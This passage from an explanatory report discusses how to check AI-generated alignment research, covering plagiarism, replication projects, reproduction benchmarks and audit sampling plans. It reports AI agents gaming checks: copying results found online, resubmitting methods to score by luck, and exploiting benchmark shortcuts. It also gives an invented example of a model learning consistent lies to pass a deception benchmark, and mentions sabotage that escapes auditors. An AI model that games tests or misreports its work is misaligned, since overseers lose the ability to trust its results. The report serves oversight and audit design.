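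One proposal matched a published method step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for what the original called a weighted adjacency matrix. Expert reviewers in the earlier study had read the proposal without noticing the match. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise ideas from published papers, then gave 36 of the results to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, which caught none.

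Experts told to expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and source authors lowered four of the ratings by at least two points. A borrowed idea can also be correct, so these figures don't measure soundness. But they do show that a reviewer's high score for novelty is weak evidence that an AI system had a new idea.

### How AI ideas fared when people tried them

The strongest of these studies, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), compared AI and human ideas under the same conditions. In it, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. The projects took 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from read the papers, with access to the code. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written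 proposals.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals but lost their lead once people had tried them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

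Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the gap may have closed since. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions. But the study shows that experts can prefer one group of ideas on paper and change their minds when they see the experimental results.

### Do human papers have the same faults?

People also leak test data, report their luckiest result and take ideas without credit. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that more than 100 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, another large language-processing conference, cited nonexistent work. ScientistTwo's audit found no such references among 1,814, so a current AI system can be better at avoiding this error than some human authors. Many of those authors had probably let an AI tool write their references, which makes it harder to say what counts as a human paper.

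The objection is partly fair, because neither Luo and colleagues nor Gupta and Pruthi examined human work for comparison. If experts looking for plagiarism also found it in 24% of human proposals, the figure for AI would be unremarkable. But if human papers share these faults, acceptance is weak evidence for both, and readers who trust human papers must be relying partly on other things, such as what they know about the authors.

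A fair comparison would combine Si and colleagues' random assignment with Luo and colleagues' access to code and logs. Researchers would randomly assign a set of alignment questions to people and AI agents, give both groups the same amount of computing power, and keep every finished paper instead of choosing the best. Auditors who didn't know which papers the AI agents wrote would check the code and logs for flaws that change the main conclusion. Ordinary reviewers would separately judge the manuscripts. The results would show how often each group's work is sound and how often reviewers pass its sound and unsound papers.

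Such a study would need to be fairly large. If 20% of the human-written papers and 40% of the AI-written papers had a serious flaw, and the auditors found every flaw, a study with about 80 papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditors found only half the flaws, the study would need about 200 papers in each group for the same chance. At 103 hours per project, the 200 human-written papers alone would require more than 20,000 hours of work.

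## What re-running the work catches, and what it misses

Someone who has a paper's code and data can check the work in four ways, from weakest to strongest: rerun the original code, analyse the same data in other reasonable ways, write new code from the paper's description, or repeat the study on new data or models. Each check exposes some errors and misses others.

| Check | An error it exposes | An error it leaves |
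|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on their data | A number in the paper that the code doesn't produce | A bug in the code, which produces the same wrong number again |
| Reanalyse the data with other reasonable choices | A result that appears only under one scoring rule | Invented or corrupted data |
| Reimplement the method from its description | A bug in the original code, or a crucial step that the paper leaves out | A method that works only because of a quirk in the dataset |
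| Repeat the study on new data or models | A lucky result, or one that depends on such a quirk | A test that doesn't measure what its name suggests |

The first check is reproduction, the second is usually called a robustness check, and the last two are forms of replication. The order is only a rough guide, because a stronger check can miss errors that a weaker one would find. A team that tries a method on new data but reuses the original code will inherit its bugs. Rerunning the code of The AI Scientist's workshop paper would likewise have reproduced the overlap between its training and test data.

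### What the raw data add

How much a checker can find depends on what the authors hand over. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports a search for false data in 526 medical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and one of the journal's editors at the time, had the individual patient records for 153 trials, each a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the rest he had the manuscript and supporting documents.

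He counted data as false if he found copied rows, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not anyone had meant to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the problems would have led a journal to retract it.

| What Carlisle had | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

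Some of the gap between 44% and 2% reflects which trials Carlisle examined closely. Until March 2019 he asked for records only when a trial looked suspicious, for example because its results were incredible or its authors had submitted false data before. The journal then began to request records for every trial from the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts.

Comparing the two periods avoids much of this problem, because the comparison includes every submission. In the first period, Carlisle had records for 5% of trials and found false data in 4% of all trials. In the second, he had records for 65% and found false data in 29% of all trials. If his judgements were right and false data were equally common in both periods, he caught at most 13% of the affected trials before the policy changed.

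Carlisle made the judgements alone and knew who the authors were, which he concedes may have exaggerated the differences between countries. He also missed problems. He edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal asked for the patient records only after publishing it. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and blocks of copied data became visible when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

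The problem may also be unusually bad in anaesthesia. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* found no sign that researchers had widely failed to assign patients at random in trials of spinal treatments. But that study used summary counts, and Carlisle's own test of summary figures had missed 84% of the trials in which he found false data.

In machine learning, a model's answer to a single test question is the equivalent of a patient record. A paper normally reports only the average score over hundreds of answers. A checker who has every answer can look for duplicates, empty replies scored as successes, and questions that also appear in the training data.

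### What large projects have found

Psychologists made replication a public issue. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies, nearly all of which had reported a statistically significant effect. Only 36% of the repeats found one.

Two more recent projects published results in April 2026. SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises its results. The Institute for Replication examined 110 newer articles in economics and political science, and Brodeur and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*.

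| Check | Project | Tested | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | SCORE | 143 papers | 74% at least roughly, 54% exactly |
| Same data, same analysis | Institute for Replication | 110 papers | 85% |
| Same data, other reasonable choices | SCORE | 100 papers, each with five or more analysts | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion |
| Same data, other reasonable choices | Institute for Replication | 2,695 significant estimates | 72% stayed significant in the same direction |
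| New data | SCORE | 164 papers | 49% |
| New data | Institute for Replication | 370 significant estimates | 87% |

The institute's 85% is probably close to the best that can be expected, because it chose journals that require authors to share data and code. In SCORE's broader sample, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Analysts got at least roughly the same result for 91% of papers when they had both the data and the code, but for 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly generous standard for "roughly", allowing results to differ by up to 15%.

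Code that runs and gives the published number can still be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the institute's studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment variable. Many didn't affect the conclusions. In 23 cases a team rewrote the analysis in different software, which is close to the third check. Three of these showed major differences from the published results, and ten showed minor ones.

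Reanalyzing a study with other reasonable methods changed the size of an effect more often than the conclusion. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), independent analysts each chose how to test one claim from a paper. Three-quarters of their reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

The two projects' figures for new data, 49% and 87%, don't conflict, because they count different things. SCORE counted whole papers and often ran new experiments. The institute counted single estimates, and its teams could use data such as a more recent round of the same survey, which is a much easier test to pass.

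A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied 13 definitions of successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The repeat may also differ from the original in an important way. If a 2009 study asked Americans about President Obama, it isn't obvious whether a repeat should ask about Obama or the current president. The drop in effect sizes is harder to dismiss. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, though some decline was likely because the team repeated only positive results.

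In SCORE, the checks were only weakly related to one another, so a reader who learns that a paper's code runs correctly can't conclude much about whether its finding would appear in new data.

SCORE also produced some of the best evidence in favour of judging work by reading it. Two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate, one through structured discussion and the other by betting, and were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. If they were equally accurate about findings that did and didn't replicate, a favourable prediction would have a likelihood ratio of a little over 3. But they only had to predict replication, whereas a conference reviewer also has to weigh novelty and interest. None of the three automated methods in the programme, which began in 2019, predicted replication consistently well.

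### Machine learning papers

Machine learning should be easier to check, since the experiments run on computers and need no human participants. In the largest manual effort, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%.

For newer papers, most of the evidence comes from AI agents. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, built a test from 100 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. They first used an AI model to check what had been released with each paper in a larger sample. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and a trained model, and 44% came with code and data but no trained model. Another 13% had no code. The rest weren't experimental or depended on something the public couldn't get.

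For each of the 100 papers, the researchers chose one result in advance and set how close an agent had to come to it. For example, an agent might have to come within a stated margin of 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. Four agents tried each paper once.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
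| Data only | 33 | 15% |

These rates measure the agents more than the papers. The researchers had confirmed that the necessary files were available, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent's main mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The four models were also well behind the best available in 2026.

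### How well the best agents do

Rerunning published code is now close to a solved problem for the best agents. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce particular results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark. In a small trial with 20 other papers, people working alone took about twice as long as people working with an agent, and the agent finished the task without human help in 19 of the 25 sessions where it was used.

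PaperBench is closer to the third check, because agents have to rebuild 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. The scores published with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are 93.0 for that model, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. Graders award points for many separate parts of each attempt, so a score of 93 doesn't mean that an agent reproduced 93% of the papers, and an agent can score well without matching a paper's main result. RECLAIM's success rate counts only full successes. On the 33 papers released without a trained model, its strongest agent got at least a partial result for 22 but fully succeeded with only nine.

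A good score also doesn't show that an agent can recognise a bad paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench consists of projects already known to be reproducible, so an agent that assumed every paper was right would be at no disadvantage. REPRO-Bench, a social science test, includes weak papers and asks the agent to rate how well each one's main findings reproduce.

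Agents that re-run a paper's work can wrongly report that it reproduces or that it doesn't. In one CORE-Bench run, an agent found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It looked up the paper's results online instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had found the right number, a grader who checked only the answer would have recorded a successful reproduction.

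The opposite mistake is to blame the paper for the agent's own failure. Suppose that all the RECLAIM papers are sound, and that an agent would always fail on an unsound one. Even with the code, data and trained model, the best agent fails on 59% of the RECLAIM papers, so its failure should lower a reader's confidence that a paper is sound only from 50% to 37%. With no code, it fails on 85%, and confidence should fall only to 46%. A stronger agent's failures would be more informative, but someone has to measure how often it fails on sound papers first.

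Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't help much. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents, the agents had solved 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%. None was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The organisers of a reproduction challenge at ICML in 2026 sensibly verified every claim that a paper was wrong.

Salunkhe and colleagues gave the logs and outputs to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, which had to trace each reported number to the run that produced it. It gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. When people graded the same runs, the model's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that accounts for both the successes the model missed and the failures it confirmed. If the model made both mistakes equally often, people would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed.

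### Can a model check its own family's work?

A lab that uses Claude to do alignment research might also use Claude to repeat it. Whether the second agent is an independent check depends on how much it has to decide for itself.

For mechanical work, the model family matters little. If an agent actually runs the code, the result is the same whichever model typed the command. The CORE-Bench results suggest that even two agents built on one model can fail in different places. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two programs that gave it different tools and instructions. On 12 tasks one version succeeded and the other failed, so both failed on only one task, which is about the overlap expected if the failures were unrelated (7 × 7 / 39, or 1.3 tasks).

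But most failures in that test were practical, such as software that wouldn't install or a run that took too long. They show little about what happens when a description is ambiguous. Suppose an agent writes in its paper that it "removed low-quality examples" but doesn't explain how. If its filter also removed the hard test questions, a second agent with the same training may well filter the same way, get the same inflated score and report that the method replicates.

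A successful replication can be much weaker evidence when the checker tends to repeat the original mistake. Suppose, with invented rates, that a replication succeeds for 80% of sound findings. If an independent checker also confirms 10% of unsound ones, a success has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 89%. If a checker from the same family repeats the original mistake often enough to confirm 50% of unsound findings, the ratio is 1.6 and confidence rises only to 62%.

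Nobody has measured these rates for alignment research. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks in its field nearly all test whether agents can re-run an analysis, and rarely examine how they design an analysis to answer a question. Using another company's model for the second agent should help somewhat, though Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many errors regardless of who built them. The second agent should also work without seeing the first one's code, because otherwise it may copy the mistake.

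### A method that reduces "deception"

Suppose an agent reports a training method that makes a language model less deceptive. The benchmark has 1,000 factual questions, and the model can answer all of them correctly. The model answers each question twice, first in a neutral conversation and then under pressure, such as from a user who wants to hear something false. The benchmark treats the neutral answer as the model's real belief and counts a deception whenever the second answer contradicts it. The agent trains the model to give matching answers, and the deception score falls from 40% to 10%.

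A second team reruns the code and gets 10%. This rules out a misreported result, but the scoring program might still count an empty reply as honest. So the team reanalyses the saved answers, leaving out empty replies and using a different model to judge contradictions. The score stays between 9% and 13%.

A bug might still have left some of the test questions in the original training data, so another team writes the training and scoring programs from the description and gets 12%. Finally, researchers write 1,000 new questions and try the method on three other models. The score falls by about three-quarters each time, so the method carries over, as Wen and colleagues' best method for supervising a stronger model did from chat preferences to mathematics.

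The method has now passed all four checks, but training a model to give matching answers can change either answer. In this invented example, the model has mostly learned to give the same dishonest answer both times.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 600 | 650 |
| True | False | 400 | 100 |
| False | False | 0 | 250 |
| **Deception score** | | **40%** | **10%** |
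| **False answers in total** | | **400** | **600** |

Under pressure, the model now gives 350 false answers, down from 400. It also gives 250 false answers in neutral conversations, where it used to give none. The benchmark counts a lie as a sincere mistake if the model tells it in both settings, so the score falls by three-quarters even though the number of lies rises by half. Re-running the benchmark reproduces the apparent improvement because every run uses the same definition of deception.

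A test of general knowledge would expose this model, because it now gets easy questions wrong. Checking answers this way wouldn't work for questions about the model's own intentions, because nobody else knows the answers. The example is also extreme. The deception benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study look for contradictions under pressure, but nothing in the results suggests that the models learned to lie consistently.

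Miske and colleagues list whether a study's measures are valid as a separate question from whether its results reproduce. CORE-Bench's measure was flawed in 20 of its original tasks, where an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Repeating the test would have given the same high scores. Nadgir and colleagues found the shortcuts by examining what successful agents had done. After they fixed or removed those tasks, the best agents still scored near 100%, so in that case the faulty measure hadn't hidden a lack of ability.

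For deception, researchers could test the benchmark on models whose lies they know about. They could teach a model invented facts, so that they know what it believes, and then train it to lie about them in neutral and pressured conversations. If that model scores well, the benchmark fails as a test of deception. A benchmark that catches it would be more credible, but researchers would still have to judge whether a model they trained to lie resembles one that learned to lie without anyone intending it.

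## How many results must be audited, and which

Running all four checks on one result can take a researcher a week, and agents produce results much faster than that. The agents that worked on ten alignment failures for Anthropic developed 1,601 training methods, which Chen and colleagues point out is far more than people could inspect by re-running them. A laboratory in this position can instead closely audit a small random sample and use it to estimate how many of the other results are bad, meaning that they have a flaw serious enough to change the conclusion.

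### The sample size

Suppose a share *p* of the results is bad and auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of picking at least one bad result, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. If 5% of the results are bad, *n* is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditors need 59 results.

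This assumes that auditors recognise every bad result they examine. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, each pick reveals a bad result with probability *d* × *p*, which replaces *p* in the formula.

| Share of results that are bad | Audits needed if auditors catch all they see | Audits needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

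Accountants work with nearly the same numbers. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American public companies. In its example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company procedure, such as approving payments. The auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably acceptable if 60 sampled items contain no failures, but not if they contain two or more.

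The same formula gives an upper limit on the share of bad results after *n* clean audits. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If auditors find nothing wrong in 100 results, the limit is about 3%, or about 6% if they catch only half of the bad results they audit. One bad result among the 100 would raise the 3% limit to about 4.7%.

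The 95% figure means that if 3% or more of the results were bad, the auditors would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3%, which also depends on how common bad results were expected to be before the audit.

### What a sample of 1,601 methods can show

In a limited pool, auditors don't pick the same result twice, so they need slightly fewer audits. If *D* of *N* results are bad, the chance that *n* picks miss them all is

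C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. If 16 of the 1,601 methods are bad, about 273 random audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The size of the pool has little effect on the number of audits needed. In a pool a hundred times larger, with the same 1% bad, the auditors would need 298 audits, only 25 more. The PCAOB standard likewise lists the number of items as having virtually no effect on the sample size, unless there are very few. A laboratory whose agents produce 160,100 methods can therefore measure their error rate with about as many audits as before. But 1% of that pool is 1,601 bad methods, and the audit will find only a handful of them.

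Sampling works badly when very few results are bad. If only one of the 1,601 methods is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* methods includes it is *n*/1,601, so a 95% chance requires 1,521 audits. With 273 audits, the chance is 17%.

If auditors find no errors in a sample of results, they can put a limit on the error rate of the whole pool, but they can't show that any particular result they didn't examine is correct. This matters little if people use the results as background reading, but it matters a lot if a laboratory is about to train its next model with one of the methods, because that decision depends on the particular method rather than the pool's average.

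The methods a laboratory wants to use may also be flawed more often than average, because it will want the highest-scoring ones and some flaws raise scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of the 1,601 methods are flawed and that a flawed method is 20 times as likely as a sound one to come first. About 17% of the winners would then be flawed, compared with 1% of all methods. The cheating that Anthropic's monitor caught doesn't show this pattern. Of the 39 methods it identified, one (2.6%) reached the top three for its alignment failure, compared with about 1.9% of all methods. Flaws that the monitor missed could still follow the pattern.

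The accounting standard deals with this problem by having auditors examine the most important items individually instead of sampling them. Auditors should do this for any item where they can't justify accepting any risk of error, such as one so large that an error in it alone could make the accounts misleading. In alignment research, this means fully checking any result that a decision depends on.

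### Measuring the auditors

The sample size depends on *d*, the auditors' detection rate. A laboratory can measure *d* by planting errors in some results, as medical journals did to test their reviewers, if someone outside the audit team mixes the altered results with the others. If the auditors find 12 of 20 planted errors, *d* is 60%.

The same figure gives an estimate of how many real errors they missed. If they also find nine real errors, and those are 60% of the total, then

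real errors present = real errors found / detection rate = 9 / 0.6 = 15

About six are still undiscovered.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors the auditors catch. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 is 36% to 81%, so the nine real errors they found could imply a total of 11 to 25. Luck also affects which real errors the auditors find, which adds more uncertainty. If they had found 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to 13–18.

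Two auditors working separately can get a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds ten real errors, the other finds nine, and six are on both lists. The second auditor found six of the first one's ten, which again suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of 15 errors. But if both overlook the same kinds of error, as two AI auditors built on similar models are likely to, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

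If planted errors are easier to find than real ones, auditors will underestimate the number of real errors. For example, if they catch 60% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, and they find nine real errors, they will estimate that there were 15 when there were about 45. A laboratory could make the test more realistic by planting mistakes that its agents have made, such as the 39 cases of cheating. Even these are probably too easy to find, because a monitor caught them.

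The auditors' procedure can't find some errors, so no detection rate can correct for them. The PCAOB standard gives the example of an auditor who writes to a company's customers to confirm the debts recorded in its books. The letters won't reveal a debt that the company never recorded, however many the auditor sends. An agent that runs 150 experiments and writes up the luckiest creates the same problem for anyone who samples from its write-ups. The auditors have to sample from a complete log of the agent's runs, which would show the other 149.

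A detection rate for honest mistakes also doesn't apply to deliberate sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found that human auditors of AI safety research were barely better than chance at spotting sabotage.

Auditors also raise false alarms. Suppose they catch 60% of bad results but wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If they examine 299 results and 1% are bad, they will flag about two bad results and 15 sound ones. The accounting standard treats false alarms as more wasteful than dangerous, because further checks normally clear the item. That is true only if someone does those checks, so the audit's budget has to include them.

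### Who checks the auditors?

Accounting shows what can happen without known answers. PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of company audits each year and report how many had serious deficiencies. For the four largest firms, the rate was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) argues that this fall is too large to be chance and too sudden to be due entirely to better auditing. During the same period, the government replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, so the inspections may have become more lenient.

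The blog post concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. Any leniency didn't extend to all auditors. Flook, reporting for the tax and accounting service Checkpoint, gives deficiency rates of 34% and 33% for the other two firms inspected annually. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for audits of brokerages. But outsiders can't tell whether the largest firms improved or the inspectors became more lenient, since either would lower the rate. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because someone records the right answer before the auditors start.

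A deficiency in these inspections means that the auditor didn't collect enough evidence, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. It also warns that inspectors concentrate on risky areas, so their results may not represent a firm's audits in general. Similarly, an alignment laboratory's auditors will probably find more errors per hour if they choose suspicious results, but they need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

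### When results are related

The sample-size formula assumes that auditors draw each result separately from the whole pool. Working in batches saves time, because an auditor who has learned one program can quickly check 20 methods that use it. But methods that share a program tend to be right or wrong together, so the twentieth check adds much less information than the first.

The formula for the effective number of judges can be adapted to such groups. The correlation *ρ* is now 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each group is entirely good or entirely bad. If auditors examine *n* results in groups of *m*, the sample carries about as much information as this number of separate draws:

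effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 results in five groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100 / 6.7, or about 15.

| Correlation within groups of 20 | Effective number of results | Limit on the bad share if all 100 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 18% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Election officials face the same choice between auditing single ballots and auditing whole precincts. Lindeman and Stark write in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) that 100 ballots drawn one at a time can be almost as informative as every ballot from 100 precincts.

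The 1,601 methods are closely related. Of the methods for flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and of those for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. The agents also posted their code on a shared forum for others to extend, so a bug in an early program could appear in dozens of later ones.

Drawing single methods at random from the full list still gives a valid limit for those 1,601 methods. It is less informative about how often the same agents would go wrong on an eleventh alignment failure, because the list covers only ten. To estimate that, a laboratory needs to add projects rather than collect more results from each one.

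Even a perfect audit of every result would miss an assumption that all the results share. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers rely on one theory of how AI assistants behave, and each would pass the audit. Someone has to list such assumptions and test them separately.

### How elections and clinical trials decide what to check

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result by hand without necessarily counting every ballot. Officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result survives the audit, and a typical limit is 10%.

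Lindeman and Stark describe a version that officials can run with a pocket calculator. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the vote. The officials start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot cast for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot cast for someone else. They confirm the result if the score passes 9.9, and count every ballot if it falls below 0.011. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, the score reaches 10.15 and the audit ends.

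On average, the audit takes 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 if the winner has 55%, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The number of ballots depends mostly on how close the result is, and only weakly on how many people voted. The same reasoning applies to a safety decision. A modest sample is enough if the decision would stand even with a third of the supporting results wrong, but the auditors need to check nearly all the results if two wrong ones would reverse it.

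Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that Texas held its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, and that 16 states already use the method. The method depends on an intact set of paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, the audit "might be mere theater". For AI agents, the equivalent of the paper ballots is a log they can't edit.

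Election officials who are still unsure can count every ballot and learn who won. Alignment research has no equivalent, because a laboratory that has checked every result may still not know whether its next model is safe.

Thorough checking can be expensive. In clinical trials, staff copy information from patients' medical records into a database, and monitors check the database against the records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this checking accounts for 25–40% of a trial's costs.

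During the pandemic, one trial of COVID-19 treatments relied on short daily checklists and central monitoring instead of comparing its data with the original records. One of its funders later demanded that comparison for some of the patients. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked 340,532 entries and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. Nine changes affected the day a patient counted as recovered, and none altered the trial's conclusions. The work cost $6.1 million and took 61,073 hours, or about 50 hours for each correction.

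That is strong evidence against checking everything in a trial whose data were already good, but weaker evidence about other trials. The hospitals and monitors chose many of the patients to check, so the sample wasn't random. Comparing entries with medical records also mainly catches copying mistakes. In the trial described in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits*, about 40% of the errors in the most critical data could be found only by comparing the data with the original records.

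ICH, the body that sets international standards for drug trials, recommends a compromise. Monitors may check samples of the data and should adjust the sample size based on what they find, but they should always compare the most critical data with the original records. Sponsors should decide in advance what level of error would trigger an investigation, and appoint auditors who are independent of the trial.

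| Field | What people always check | What they sample | What leads to more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Items large enough to mislead by themselves | The remaining items | More errors than expected, or any fraud |
| Clinical trials | The most critical data | Other data | Errors beyond a limit set in advance |
| Elections | That the list of stored ballots matches the reported total | Individual ballots | Too little evidence that the winner won |

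### An audit plan for one pipeline

Suppose a laboratory has 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures, like the pool in Chen and colleagues' study. It wants to train its next model using the best method for each failure, and to let researchers and agents build on the others. The hours in this plan are assumptions.

Auditors always make three checks. They first check the scoring program, the benchmarks, the logs and the monitor that approves code, because a bug in any of these could affect all 1,601 methods. Computers then retrain every method with a new random seed, and people investigate any score that changes a lot. Each method trains for about 30 minutes on one chip, so retraining them all takes about 800 hours of chip time, plus the time for scoring. This second check would catch unchanged methods that were resubmitted and scored higher by luck, the most common kind of cheating in the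 study. Finally, a team fully checks each of the ten methods chosen for the next model. The team reruns, reanalyses and rewrites the experiment, repeats it on new data and models, and examines what the trained model has learned.

After the agents have finished, auditors draw 100 of the remaining methods at random, spread across the ten failures in proportion to the number of methods for each. They spend four hours on each method, reading the code, logs, training data and write-up. Another 20 methods with planted errors are mixed in. If the auditors find 12 of these, their estimated detection rate is 60%. If they also find no errors in the 100 sampled methods, the upper limit on the share of bad methods is about 3 / (100 × 0.6), or 5%. If their true detection rate is only 36%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the limit is about 8%.

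**Escalated.** A second auditor, who hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, examines every method that the first one flags. When they confirm a bad result, they search the methods that share its code or data. The laboratory also commits in advance to these rules:

- If the 100 sampled methods contain no bad ones, people may build on the rest of the pool.
- If they contain one, auditors draw another 100, and the pool passes only if those are all clean.
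- If they contain two or more, or the second sample contains any, nobody may use a method from the pool until it has had its own full check.
- If one of the ten chosen methods fails, the laboratory drops it and gives the next best one a full check.
- If an agent has tried to mislead the auditors, sampling stops. Independent auditors examine everything by that version of the agent that the laboratory plans to rely on.

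The second sample gives a bad pool another chance to pass. With a detection rate of 60%, a pool with 5% bad methods would pass about 5.5% of the time, slightly more than the usual 5%. The rules are also fairly strict with good pools, since a pool with only 1% bad methods would pass about 73% of the time.

| Work | Calculation | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Check the shared parts | | 60 |
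| Look into scores that changed on re-running | | 20 |
| Full checks of the chosen methods | 10 × 40 hours | 400 |
| Random sample | 100 × 4 hours | 400 |
| Planted errors, including preparation | 20 × 7 hours | 140 |
| Second opinions on flagged methods | 10 × 8 hours | 80 |
| Searches for related errors | 2 × 20 hours | 40 |
| **Total** | | **1,140** |

A second sample would add 400 hours. The basic plan would cost $171,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Five agents working on each of ten failures for the full 48 hours would cost $9,600 at the study's rate of $4 an hour, not counting the chips, so the audit would cost about 18 times as much. A full check of every method would take 64,040 hours, or more than 30 years of one person's work.

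The laboratory could save 360 hours by using only one of the ten methods in its next model. Lowering the limit for the rest of the pool from 5% to 1% would take about 2,000 hours, because auditors with a 60% detection rate would need about 500 clean audits. AI auditors could do much of that reading, but the laboratory would have to measure their detection rate with planted errors too, and check whether they miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code.
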